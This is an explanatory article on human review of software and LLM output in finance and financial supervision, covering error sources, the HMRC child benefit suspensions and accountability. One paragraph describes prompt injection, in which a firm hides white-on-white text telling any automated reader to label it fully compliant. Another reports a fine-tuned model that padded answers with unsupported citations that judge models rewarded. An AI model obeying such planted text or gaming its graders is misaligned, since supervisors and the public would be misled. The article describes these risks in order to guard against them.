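# Human review of machine-processed information in finance and financial supervision

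## What the machine does and where a person comes in

Human review of machine-processed information means having a person check what software has read, calculated or written, either before an organisation relies on it or soon enough afterwards to correct it. Banks, insurers and investment firms use software to extract figures from documents, score credit applicants, flag suspicious payments and draft letters. Financial supervisors, the public authorities that oversee these firms, receive more documents than their staff can comfortably read and have begun to use similar software to process them. Firms and supervisors eventually act on the output, for example by refusing a loan or opening an investigation, so a figure misread at an earlier step can lead them to treat a customer or firm unfairly.

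Some of the software follows fixed rules that a programmer wrote, such as an instruction to report every cash deposit above a certain sum. Some of it consists of statistical models that learn patterns from past cases. The newest kind is generative AI, which produces new text or images on request. Its main form in finance is the large language model (LLM), which learns from very large amounts of text.

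### What the software does with information

Extraction turns a document into data. For example, a bank's software reads the salary on a payslip and enters it in a loan application. If the payslip is a scan, optical character recognition must first convert the image into characters. The output is short, and a reviewer (the person who checks a machine's output and can accept, change or reject it) can compare it with the page if they have the page and know where to look.

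Matching means comparing two records to decide whether they agree or belong together, as when a bank checks customers' names against a sanctions list. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), a stocktake for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) of the Bank for International Settlements, describes similar tools that authorities use to compare a firm's submission with its other regulatory reports, or to look for public information missing from its financial statements.

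Scoring gives a case a number or a grade. A credit score, for example, estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. One authority in Prenio's survey is developing an LLM tool that reads the minutes of board meetings and reports how far each director dominates the discussion. Such a score is harder to check than a salary, because the reviewer can't look it up on a page and has to read the minutes and form a view.

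Flagging separates the cases a person will look at from those probably nobody will. Banks do this with millions of transactions to find money laundering. One authority is building such a tool for recovery plans, in which systemically important banks explain how they would recover from severe stress. The tool checks whether the required elements are there, classifies them, gives a rationale and marks the points that need a closer look. Supervisors make the final evaluation.

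Prenio found that most of the generative tools authorities already had in use drafted and edited inspection reports, decision documents and letters to firms, or summarised and translated news articles and filings. Staff often used publicly available products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Several authorities were also developing chatbots that answer questions about their own regulations. These rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a store of approved documents for relevant passages and passes them to the LLM with the question. The answer can then include citations for a reviewer to check.

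Prenio sorts most of the supervisory tools into basic document processing, knowledge management (the regulation chatbots) and document review. The difference between the last two matters most to whoever checks the output. With a knowledge tool, the supervisor applies the rule that the tool finds, while a document-review tool also applies the rule, so the supervisor checks an assessment instead of making one. In early 2025 most tools in use were still for basic document processing, and authorities were experimenting mainly with the other two types.

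### An authority with 400 reports

A single tool usually combines several of these operations. Prenio gives an example from payments supervision. Every year supervisors receive compliance assurance reports on many payment service providers (money services businesses and e-money issuers that are not banks). The firms' external auditors write the reports, which are long and have no common format; some are scanned PDFs, others PowerPoint slides or tables. One authority therefore built a tool in which a text-recognition module extracts the text and an LLM module summarises it by topic and categorises the firm's level of compliance. The results go to a dashboard, which helps supervisors decide which firms to examine next and which should face enforcement action.

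An invented authority with a tool of roughly this design receives 400 assurance reports a year, one for each firm. The machine extracts 25 fields from each report, including the period the audit covers, the amount of customer money the firm held at year end and the number of breaches the auditor recorded. It also labels each firm compliant, partly compliant or non-compliant. That makes 10,000 fields and 400 labels a year. The pipeline, the chain of steps from source data to the output someone relies on, starts with an auditor's PDF and ends at a planning meeting where the head of payments supervision chooses which firms to visit.

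The right answer for most fields is somewhere in the report, but a label is a judgement that depends on both the facts in the report and a reading of the rules. The volume also makes checking difficult. If an analyst needed one minute to find each field in the report and compare it, 10,000 fields would take one person about 167 hours, or more than four 40-hour weeks, not including time to check the labels. The authority wanted the tool so that its staff would not have to read 400 long reports, and someone has to decide how much of the saved time to spend on checking.

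### In, on and over the loop

Practitioners describe the person's position with three phrases. The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information and produces an output, which then takes effect.

With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves each output or action before it takes effect. For example, if a bank's software recommends refusing a mortgage, the bank sends the refusal only after a credit officer has looked at the file and agreed.

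With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, a card-fraud system blocks suspicious payments within moments. An analyst monitors the blocks and can release a payment or suspend a rule, but by then the customer's card has already been declined at the till.

With a human over the loop, a person sets the system's goals and limits and reviews its results in aggregate. For example, an insurer might let software pay small travel claims automatically. A claims manager sets the maximum amount and reviews the monthly totals, but no employee looks at individual claims.

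The authority with 400 reports could choose any of these. An analyst could confirm all 25 fields and the label for each firm before the entry reaches the dashboard. The entries could also appear immediately, while an analyst watches and corrects them. Or the head of the unit could set the criteria for the labels and check once a quarter how many firms fall under each. Mixtures are also possible and probably common. The authority might require approval for every "non-compliant" label, because that label can lead to enforcement, and let the others through. If the machine wrongly labelled a firm compliant, the error would then go unnoticed because no one would have opened the firm's report.

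It helps to ask which step the person controls. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the mortgage case, the prediction is a probability of default, the recommendation is to refuse, the decision belongs to the credit officer, and the execution is sending the letter. A bank that automates only the first two steps has a human in the loop. If it also automates the decision, an employee may still post the letter, but nobody reviews the refusal.

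The phrases also leave out effort. They define when the person can act and with what power, but not how long the person looks or what material they have. A credit officer who approves 300 recommendations in an afternoon is formally in the loop for all of them.

Lawyers and engineers have drawn finer scales for agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions using tools, with limited human direction. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* describes one level at which the agent takes no action even though it could, which suits work where mistakes are costly. At another level, the user and the agent work on separate tasks, and the user can see the agent's work and take control of it at any time.

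### The reviewer and the accountable person

The reviewer is often not the person accountable for the result, who must explain and justify it and can face consequences for it. In the invented authority, a junior analyst checks the fields, and the head of payments supervision decides which firms to examine. If a firm complains that the authority singled it out because of a misread figure, the head, who may never have seen the report, has to explain the choice to the authority's board or to a court.

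British regulation treats oversight of AI and accountability for it as separate questions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, published examples of good and poor AI practice in October 2026. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) interprets these examples to mean that a firm should be able to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that at most firms business leaders and executive management are responsible for AI systems and their outputs. Few people of that rank compare extracted fields with scanned pages, so they depend on a reviewer's checks and answer for errors that only the reviewer could have seen.

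### How far supervisors use these tools

Prenio's figures come from a survey of members of the Informal Suptech Network, a forum that the FSI set up for authorities to discuss supervisory technology, or "suptech". Forty-two authorities replied between January and March 2025, in almost equal numbers from advanced and emerging economies. Of these, 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, including 12 that were using it. Only one had a generative tool that was necessary to complete a supervisory process. Staff at most of the others used the tools as they saw fit.

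Older kinds of software are more widely used. Prenio (2024) reports in *Peering through the hype* that 44 of 50 authorities in a 2023 survey had deployed suptech tools. In a separate survey of 32 authorities in early 2024, 53% had at least one tool that was critical to their work, and almost all of them took "critical" to mean indispensable to all or part of a supervisory process. Authorities in the 2024 survey that assess whether a tool has succeeded nearly always look at how much staff use it, and only a small minority count the supervisory issues it has identified. Heavy use could also mean that staff trust the tool too much.

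A supervisor who consults a chatbot by choice can still work without it, and so has an independent view to compare with its answer. Once a process cannot run without the tool, that view may no longer exist. Inaccuracy was one of the two obstacles that authorities cited most often, but Prenio suspects they worry less about it while the tools remain reference aids.

All this describes early 2025, and authorities' work has progressed since. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA is building tools to oversee 60,000 firms that will come under its anti-money-laundering remit in 2028, and an agent to supervise around 9,000 smaller firms that report wholesale market transactions. Staff seem unlikely to be able to confirm every output at that scale.

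### How far firms use them

The most useful series on firms is the survey of the British financial sector that the Bank of England and the FCA run every two years. The 2024 edition covered 118 firms, of which 75% used AI. Some 55% of the reported use cases involved a degree of automated decision-making, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, and 2% were fully autonomous.

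The next edition appeared on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, 86% of them used AI, and generative AI made up 56% of all the systems they reported. A smaller group of 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which asked about agents, and 80% of that group had deployed them. The table below shows how autonomous those agents were. The shares overlap because a firm can run several kinds of agent. The last column approximately matches each degree of autonomy to one of the three loops, which the regulators did not use as categories.

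| What the agent may do | Share of the 105 firms | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| Support a decision | 80% | In the loop |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | On or over the loop, depending on whether anyone watches |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | In the loop for those actions only |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | Over the loop |

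The 2% figures for 2024 and 2026 cannot be compared directly, because the first is a share of use cases and the second is a share of firms. A firm counts once, however many payments its autonomous agent handles. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between editions, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

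Firms do seem cautious about letting AI take consequential actions. No more than 9% of the firms expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

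Figures from elsewhere vary widely, and much of the variation probably comes from who was asked and what they understood an agent to be. Seers (2026) cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of finance firms used agentic AI. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports on a survey that Hong Kong's securities regulator conducted in July and August 2026 of 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed local affiliates; 30% of respondents used agents and another 25% were piloting them. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, in which 82% said their banks used generative AI for decision-making and 41% reported agentic AI. Two of the organisations behind that survey, SAS and Microsoft, sell AI software, and "for decision-making" could cover anything from a summary in a credit file to an automatic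 refusal.

In the FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026, Sheldon Mills wrote that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The Bank of England's Sarah Breeden, quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*, doubts that a human can realistically be in the loop for every action an agent takes. For now, human approval and review before deployment are widespread among the British firms, according to Lewis Silkin. Checks on running systems are rarer. According to DIGIT, only around half of firms carry out ongoing monitoring, and around half carry out periodic review. Many firms can therefore show that a person approved a system but have little evidence of how well the system or its reviewers have performed since.

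## Finding where errors enter

Whether a reviewer can catch an error depends largely on the step at which it enters the pipeline. In the invented authority with 400 reports, the reviewer's screen shows 25 fields and a label for each firm. The reviewer can see there that an audit period ends before it begins, but a misread sum of customer money is usually found only when an analyst opens the auditor's report. Even then, some errors go unnoticed because the report itself is wrong, or because the software misjudges a whole group of firms while each entry looks reasonable on its own.

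### Errors already in the source

Software can read a document correctly and still produce a wrong figure if the document is wrong, incomplete or out of date. Araujo, Bruno and colleagues call this "garbage in garbage out" in *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* and consider it a significant limitation of general-purpose LLMs.

Outdated information is probably the most ordinary case. A bank's file may still hold the salary a customer earned before she lost her job, and a credit model then scores her on it. A firm might also upload last year's report to the invented authority by mistake, and the software would then fill in all 25 fields accurately from that report.

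Missing data is harder to catch, because the software often has to put something in the field. A zero under "breaches recorded" on the dashboard can mean that the auditor found none or that the page listing the breaches was missing from the PDF. An analyst who opens the PDF may spot the missing page, but finding a breach the auditor overlooked requires information from outside the report, such as customer complaints or the firm's bank statements.

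### Reading text and tables

Text recognition software compares the shapes on a scanned page with known characters and picks the most likely match. It may read a smudged 3 as an 8, drop a decimal point, or join a footnote number to the end of a figure, so that 450 with footnote 2 becomes 4,502. Tables are harder to read correctly than running text because the meaning of each number depends on its row, its column heading and a unit that may appear only once, at the top. If the software misplaces a column boundary, it may mistake last year's customer money for this year's. If it misses the words "in £ thousand", a firm that holds £4.2 million appears to hold £4,200.

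If this year's figure is £4.2 million, a reviewer might well question £4,200 on sight, but hardly anyone would question last year's £3.9 million. With the source page open, checking the figure takes seconds, provided the software has recorded which page and cell it used.

### Linking records

Linking records is easy when both files hold the same reliable identifier. Otherwise the software compares names, addresses and dates of birth and accepts any pair that is similar enough. If the threshold is too loose, the software links records of different people, and a sanctions check can block an innocent customer who shares a name with a listed person. If it is too strict, the software misses true matches, for example when a person's name has changed through marriage or a company has renamed itself, and a listed person can open an account.

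A reviewer who sees only "match" or "no match" can't judge whether the result is correct. The software can also link the right person to incomplete records. In 2025, thousands of British families lost their child benefit for weeks or months because of this.

### The child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but HMRC relies on them to report the move and may hear nothing from them between a child's birth and 16th birthday. In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home Office, the interior ministry, about using international travel records to find claimants who had left. The fullest account of this work is the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

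Both departments knew the records had gaps. Carriers supply the passenger details before departure, so the records include people who booked and never travelled. The UK does not currently collect border control data when people leave, and the systems the Home Office uses for data sharing did not hold data on arrivals. The Home Office advised HMRC that it could use the travel data to start an enquiry but not to settle where someone lived.

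In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned those whose flight records over the previous 12 months suggested an absence of at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then looked these people up in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, and dropped anyone who seemed to have kept working in the UK. That removed 527 of the 4,183 matches. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants while it made enquiries, and found 61% of them ineligible.

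For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end, after payments had stopped. The experienced staff were not available in time, and HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The travel records also covered five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC had not planned and did not notice until the rollout was under way. The matching returned about the same share of claimants as in the pilot, so the total did not reveal the change.

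By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Some had cancelled a trip. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others had flown out but returned by ferry or train, which the flight data did not cover. Others had flown from Northern Ireland and returned across the land border from Ireland. Some claims were for children born after the supposed absence.

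Calls from claimants increased during October, and journalists and members of parliament took up their cases. At the end of the month HMRC stopped opening enquiries and brought back a simpler PAYE check. That check alone led HMRC to reinstate 5,327 payments by mid-November.

HMRC's chief executive gave the latest figures in a September letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). Of about 23,700 cases closed by 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed around 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, so about 61% of these suspensions affected people it found entitled to the money. In Northern Ireland the figure was 744 out of 826, or 90%. HMRC estimates that the rollout prevented around £60 million in incorrect payments.

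Some published counts of wronged claimants are lower than 14,400. The National Audit Office's press notice *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* refers to over 8,000 eligible claimants, and apparently leaves out the 5,327 whom the later PAYE check cleared. The date of a count also matters. HMRC confirmed eligible people faster than it ruled others out, so the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in December to 41% by February. HMRC also let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of proof, so some of the 14,400 may not have been entitled.

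HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making and that its staff decided on each suspension, so people handled all 23,794 cases. They were reviewing records of a departure with no recorded return, which did not show whether the claimant had boarded the plane. The PAYE check could show this because wage records come from employers and are independent of airline data. Even so, better data have not made the match reliable. HMRC restarted in March 2026 with the PAYE check, added ferry and rail records, and at least a month for claimants to reply before any suspension. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July were ineligible, a share that may rise if ineligible cases again take longer to close.

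### Retrieving the wrong passage

In retrieval-augmented generation, the LLM receives only the few passages that the search ranks closest to the question. The search can return an outdated version of a rule, or the matching section of another company's report. The LLM may then accurately summarise the wrong passage. One authority in Prenio's survey is trying to prevent this with dictionaries of acronyms and a more complex ranking of passages by meaning.

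Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, measured how much accuracy falls when an answer draws on several documents. They asked 17 models 7,500 questions about filings that 43 companies made to the US securities regulator between 2020 and 2025. A third of the questions needed one passage, a third compared companies, and a third followed one company over several years. Accuracy was 14.35% lower on comparisons between companies than on single-passage questions, and 18.60% lower on changes over time. The models confused firms and years and described differences that were not in the filings. When a search supplied the passages, it often returned ones from the wrong company or year.

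The test has weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the models tested, also drafted the questions and helped grade the answers, although people reviewed every question. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so current models probably make fewer errors. The pattern seems more likely to last, since every additional document is another chance to pick the wrong one. For the invented authority, a request for a firm's breaches this year is the easier kind of question, and asking whether breaches have risen since 2023 is the harder kind.

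Some errors are specific to regulatory text. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,138 questions that firms had put to the European Banking Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority, together with the official answers. The models they used to draft answers sometimes cited the wrong article of the right law, cited a version that was no longer or not yet in force, or made up an article or a numerical threshold. A compliance officer who knows the law well might recognise a wrong article number, but most people would have to look it up.

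The citations in a retrieval tool's answers help only if someone opens the documents, because a citation that supports a sentence looks the same on screen as one that doesn't. Rakhmasari and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 39–77% of leading models' cited claims proved correct, and adding retrieval did not close the gap.

### What the language model adds, drops and miscalculates

An LLM produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. This process can produce statements that the source doesn't support, called hallucinations, which read as fluently as supported ones. For example, a summary of an assurance report might mention a "remediation plan agreed with the board" because such reports usually contain one, even though this report doesn't. The reviewer has to search the report to discover the error.

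Omissions are harder to find than inventions, because a reviewer can see an invented sentence and question it. If a summary of an auditor's report leaves out the paragraph in which the auditor says that the firm mixed customers' money with its own, nothing in the summary prompts the reviewer to look for it. The reviewer has to read the whole report to find the omission.

Arithmetic errors can be easier to find, because a reviewer who has the inputs can repeat the calculation. How often models make them depends heavily on the task. *FinVerBench* (2026) reports that in FAITH, a 2025 test, the best models were right 95.6% of the time when they looked up a single value and almost never when they had to combine several in a calculation. It also describes an experiment in which models' predictions became no better than chance after researchers altered the numbers in financial statements. The models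 may have been recalling companies from their training data instead of analysing the statements. If so, they are less dependable on small, obscure firms, which include most of the invented authority's payment firms, than on famous ones.

Models have since become much better at mathematics, so the near-zero result is probably out of date. Either way, an organisation can avoid most of the problem by using the LLM to find the numbers and ordinary code to add them up.

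Some errors show up as contradictions within a document, which a careful reader can catch without any other source. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) describes a benchmark built on financial documents with expert-verified errors. These include impossible dates, misused terms and a passage whose claims about passenger growth contradict the table of passenger numbers. The models tested on finding the errors did worse where the financial logic was complex, so a second model is better at catching wrong dates than flawed arguments.

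### ASIC's trial of machine summaries

In January and February 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), Australia's financial services regulator, had Amazon Web Services use Meta's Llama 2 model to summarize public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Five ASIC employees scored these summaries and human-written ones without being told that a machine had written some of them. According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024), the human summaries earned 61 of 75 points (81%) and the machine's earned 35 (47%).

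The gap varied with the task. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* reports that the humans scored 15 points and the machine 5 for a brief account of where each submission mentioned ASIC. The humans also scored poorly on recommendations for regulating conflicts of interest, where they led by only 8 to 5.

The assessors' comments quoted in interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good* illustrate most of the errors described above. One machine summary contained analysis that was not in the submission, while the human summary noted that there were no references to ASIC. Another missed much of a submission's commentary on ASIC, some of which appeared under the heading "corporate regulator". A third listed recommendations from an attachment as if they belonged to the submission. The assessors thought such summaries could create more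 work because somebody would have to check them against the originals.

The 47% result is dated and isn't a sound estimate for a tool bought today. The testers had only a week to tune the model and its instructions. There were only five assessors, and three of them said afterwards that they had suspected an AI trial. AWS also noted that promising newer models came out while the trial was running.

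Findings on newer models doing similar work are scattered, and none includes a score comparable to ASIC's. The writer at interest.co.nz asked Llama 3.1 to summarise his own article about the trial. The summary was mostly right but described Meta's Llama 2 as Amazon's model, an error he thought a non-technical reader might miss. Research at the Bank of Italy, which Araujo and colleagues summarise, found LLM summaries useful, though readers with more education and more familiarity with the bank's *Economic Bulletin* tended to prefer human ones. The readers who know the subject best, whom an organisation would want as reviewers, therefore seem to find the most to object to.

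### Models that learned from the past

A statistical model relies on the patterns in its training data continuing to hold. If a bank fitted its credit model to years of low interest rates, the model may underestimate defaults once rates rise, because some borrowers who could afford a loan at 2% can't afford it at 6%. Specialists call this drift. Each score still looks normal, and a reviewer with the complete file would confirm that the model used the right salary and debts. The error becomes visible only months later, when the bank compares predicted with actual defaults.

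Models also learn from past decisions, including unfair ones. Suppose a bank's loan officers used to refuse applicants from certain districts more often than their finances justified. A model trained to imitate those officers will mark down applicants from the same districts. Deleting ethnicity or nationality from the data doesn't solve this, because the postcode carries some of the same information. The bank also can't tell from its data which refusals were mistakes, because it knows how loans turned out only for the applicants it accepted.

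Supervisors face a similar problem. If the invented authority has mostly inspected small money-transfer firms, it has found most of its breaches there, and a model trained on its findings will recommend more inspections of these firms. Inspectors then find more breaches, which are used to train the next model. A reviewer who looks at one refusal or one proposed visit sees a defensible result. Detecting this kind of bias requires comparing outcomes between groups, including people or firms that the old process would not have selected.

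### Why most alerts can be false

Flagging software can produce many false alerts even when it works well, because honest transactions far outnumber suspicious ones. Suppose a bank screens one million payments, of which 100 involve laundered money. Its software flags 90 of the 100 and also flags 1% of the honest payments. The analysts receive 9,999 false alerts and 90 true ones, so about 99% of the alerts are false even though the software classified about 99% of the payments correctly.

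People use "false-positive rate" for both the share of honest payments that are flagged (the 1%) and the share of alerts that are false (the 99%), so readers need to check which one a figure describes. Real rates are also hard to establish, because a bank that closes an alert seldom learns whether the money was clean. It knows only that its analyst found no reason to report it. The child benefit figures are unusual because HMRC followed nearly every flag to a decision. It found that about 61% of the flags were wrong.

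An analyst who can see the customer's history can dismiss many false alerts. But the ten laundered payments that the software missed never reach an analyst, so checking the alerts more carefully would not find them.

### Totals, updates, planted text and misuse

Totals can hide errors that someone would notice in individual cases. If the software wrongly raises ten firms to "compliant" and wrongly lowers ten others, the quarterly count stays the same. HMRC's stable match rate hid a fivefold extension of the travel period in this way. Averages can also hide errors. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, although many had earned it in only part of the year. A manager over the loop who sees only totals will struggle to find such errors and needs to see some of the individual cases too.

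Many organisations use an LLM run by a supplier, who can change it without telling them. After an update, the same instructions and the same report may produce a different label. Suppose that in June the invented authority's tool starts labelling borderline firms "compliant" when in May it would have labelled them "partly compliant". Each June label looks sensible even when checked against the auditor's report, because a borderline case supports either label. The authority could detect the change by regularly running the same set of old reports through the tool and comparing the labels.

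Someone can also plant text in a document to mislead the model, which is known as prompt injection. This can work because an LLM receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text and doesn't reliably keep them apart. A firm that wanted to escape inspection could add a line in white letters on a white background telling any automated reader to classify it as fully compliant. Text recognition that works from an image of the page may miss the line, but many tools read the text stored inside the PDF, where the colour makes no difference. An analyst who opened the PDF to check the label would see an ordinary page and would have to look at the extracted text to find the line.

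Lastly, people can misuse a correct output. Many of the Home Office matches correctly showed that a person had booked an outbound flight and that the data held no record of a return, but HMRC treated them as sufficient reason to stop a payment. In the invented authority, the field "number of breaches recorded" may be right for every firm, but if the head of payments supervision uses it to rank firms, those with the most thorough auditors will come last. A reviewer who checks the field against the report would approve it every time, because the mistake happens later, in a meeting the reviewer may not attend.

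### How errors compound

Suppose a pipeline has five steps: text recognition, linking, retrieval, extraction and labelling. Each is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning that a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all five are right is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951.

If a document passes through five steps, each 99% accurate and with errors independent of one another, about 49 of every 1,000 documents will contain at least one error. With ten steps, the number rises to 96. A supplier that promises 99% accuracy at each step is therefore not promising 99% accuracy for the whole process, although some errors will change nothing that matters and a later step may catch others.

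In practice, errors often share a cause. Suppose one document in ten is a bad scan. Each step is always right on clean documents and right 90% of the time on bad scans. Averaged over all documents, each step is still right 99% of the time, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The probability that all five steps are right on a bad scan is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chance of a right result over all documents is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.59 ≈ 0.959.

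The number of spoiled documents has fallen from 49 to 41 in 1,000, and all 41 are among the 100 bad scans. A reviewer who knows this can read those 100 documents and has a chance of finding every error, whereas 100 documents picked at random would include about four of the 41. If every step failed on exactly the same documents, only 10 in 1,000 would be spoiled.

Errors with a shared cause can also cluster in time. An average accuracy of 99% over ten years could mean nine perfect years and one in which a vendor's update made one in ten results wrong. An authority that measured its error rate during one of the perfect years would be unprepared for the errors from that update.

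Errors shared between steps do the most damage when one step is supposed to check another. Suppose the extraction step gets 10 of 1,000 figures wrong and a second model catches nine out of ten wrong figures. If the two models err independently, one wrong figure remains. But if both work from the same garbled scan, the second model may confirm all ten. A person who compares a figure with the extracted text instead of the original page can miss the same errors, and also makes mistakes of their own.

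Rakhmasari and colleagues found a shared blind spot of this kind. They trained several versions of a small model, Llama 3.2, to answer the European regulatory questions. Three other models, each from a different family, then graded the answers to 100 questions not used in training. The judges gave their highest marks to a version trained to imitate good answers, but that version scored lowest in a separate rule-based comparison with the citations in the official answers. It had learned to write longer answers with three times as many citations, most of them unsupported, and the judges had treated the large number of citations as evidence. The test was small and the models are not the strongest available, but it shows that three checkers can agree because they make the same mistake. Checking the citations by a different method exposed the mistake, much as wage records exposed the cancelled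 flights.

The table gives the answer for each kind of error. "From the output alone" means the reviewer has the dashboard entry, letter or alert but not the material it was based on.

| Where the error enters | Example | Could a reviewer notice from the output alone? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, missing or stale source data | A missing page turns into zero breaches | Rarely | The original for a missing page; an outside source for a false statement |
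| Text and table recognition | Last year's customer money under this year's heading | Only if the value is implausible | The original page |
| Linking records | A claimant flies out and returns by ferry | No | A second, independent source, such as wage records |
| Retrieval | A rule that is no longer in force | Only with expert knowledge | The cited document and its date |
| Hallucination | A remediation plan that doesn't exist | Rarely | A search of the source |
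| Omission | No mention that the firm mixed customers' money with its own | No | Reading the whole source |
| Arithmetic | A wrong total | Yes, if the inputs are shown | Repeating the sum |
| Past conditions no longer hold | A credit model from years of low interest rates | No | Predictions compared with later outcomes |
| Bias from past decisions | Repeated inspections of the same kind of firm | No | Outcomes compared between groups, including unselected cases |
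| Aggregation | Ten firms wrongly raised and ten wrongly lowered | No | The individual cases |
| Vendor update | Borderline firms become "compliant" in June | No | Rerunning a fixed set of old documents |
| Planted text | White letters on a white page | No | The text as the model received it |
| Misuse of a correct output | Breach counts used to rank firms | No, because the output is right | Asking what decision the output will support |

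## Deciding who answers for the result, and why that calls for a person

When an error gets past the reviewer and does harm, somebody has to explain it. After the child benefit suspensions, HMRC's chief executive had to account to a parliamentary committee for decisions that more junior staff had made. This need for someone to answer is the usual argument for having a person check what a machine produces. Few people dispute the need, but it justifies a human check for only some outputs.

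### The argument in five steps

1. When an organisation's decision seriously affects someone, somebody must answer for it.
2. Answering means giving reasons for the decision and bearing consequences if the reasons are inadequate.
3. Software can do neither in the required sense.
4. A person who examined the result and could have changed it can do both.
5. Therefore a person should review the result.

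The second step follows Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the invented authority with 400 reports, the actor is the head of payments supervision, and the forum might be the authority's board or a court. If the head only publishes an explanation that nobody can question, the authority is transparent but has not been held to account.

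An LLM can write a fluent paragraph on why it labelled a firm non-compliant, but that paragraph may not describe what produced the label, and the model may give a different reason if someone asks again. Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, also point out that fines, lost pay and public shaming mean little to AI in its current form. So does disqualification from serving as a director, which they compare to a death penalty for managers. An organisation can repair the service by retraining or switching off a faulty model, but this doesn't give the model a reason to be careful beforehand.

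In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias explained why it can be difficult to hold the software's maker or user responsible instead. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine if that person knows how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict, so it seems unfair to blame either. For example, a bank could say that its credit model learned on its own to give lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes, and the vendor could say that the model learned this from the bank's data. Matthias concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close this gap.

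The fifth step also doesn't follow from the fourth. Under the fourth step, reviewing a result puts a person in a position to answer for it, but this doesn't rule out other ways. The conclusion requires an extra premise, that nobody can answer for a result that no person examined. Banks have long assumed the opposite, since their chief executives answer for loans they have never seen.

### Making a manager responsible

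Buckley and colleagues make the most detailed case for personal responsibility in finance. They begin with the "black box" problem, the risk that an AI system causes harm that people didn't foresee or can't explain. They doubt that supervisors can deal with this risk from outside the firm. Vendors often understand their algorithms far better than the banks that buy them, and have commercial reasons not to explain them. A system's effects can change with its data. AI systems also react to each other, as when trading algorithms cause a sudden crash. If something goes wrong, a regulator usually has to prove negligence or bad intent, which is hard when it can't establish how the system worked.

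Their solution is to make named senior managers responsible for the AI in their areas and to stop them from using the black box as a defence. A manager whose career is at risk has a strong reason to demand information that the supervisor can't easily get. The paper adds three tools:

- Before a firm buys or deploys an AI system, the manager must carry out due diligence, which includes looking for gaps and bias in its data.
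- While the system is in use, someone must be able to explain its functions, limits and risks to the people entitled to an explanation, such as a regulator or a court.
- An independent committee with mixed expertise advises on the system, while management and the board remain responsible.

This answers Matthias in a practical way. The manager may not have been able to predict what the model would do, but chose to use it and can answer for that choice. Whether the manager is also morally to blame for an unforeseeable error is a separate question, which a regulator can often leave open.

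A senior manager who neither collected the data nor wrote the code may understand the system no better than the supervisor does. Buckley and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that personal liability will push managers to improve their controls, and that a system can have an off switch. If the controls still fail, the manager and the board remain responsible. This reply seems only partly convincing. Liability can't give managers knowledge that nobody has, though fear of a penalty can make them ask better questions or refuse to buy a system.

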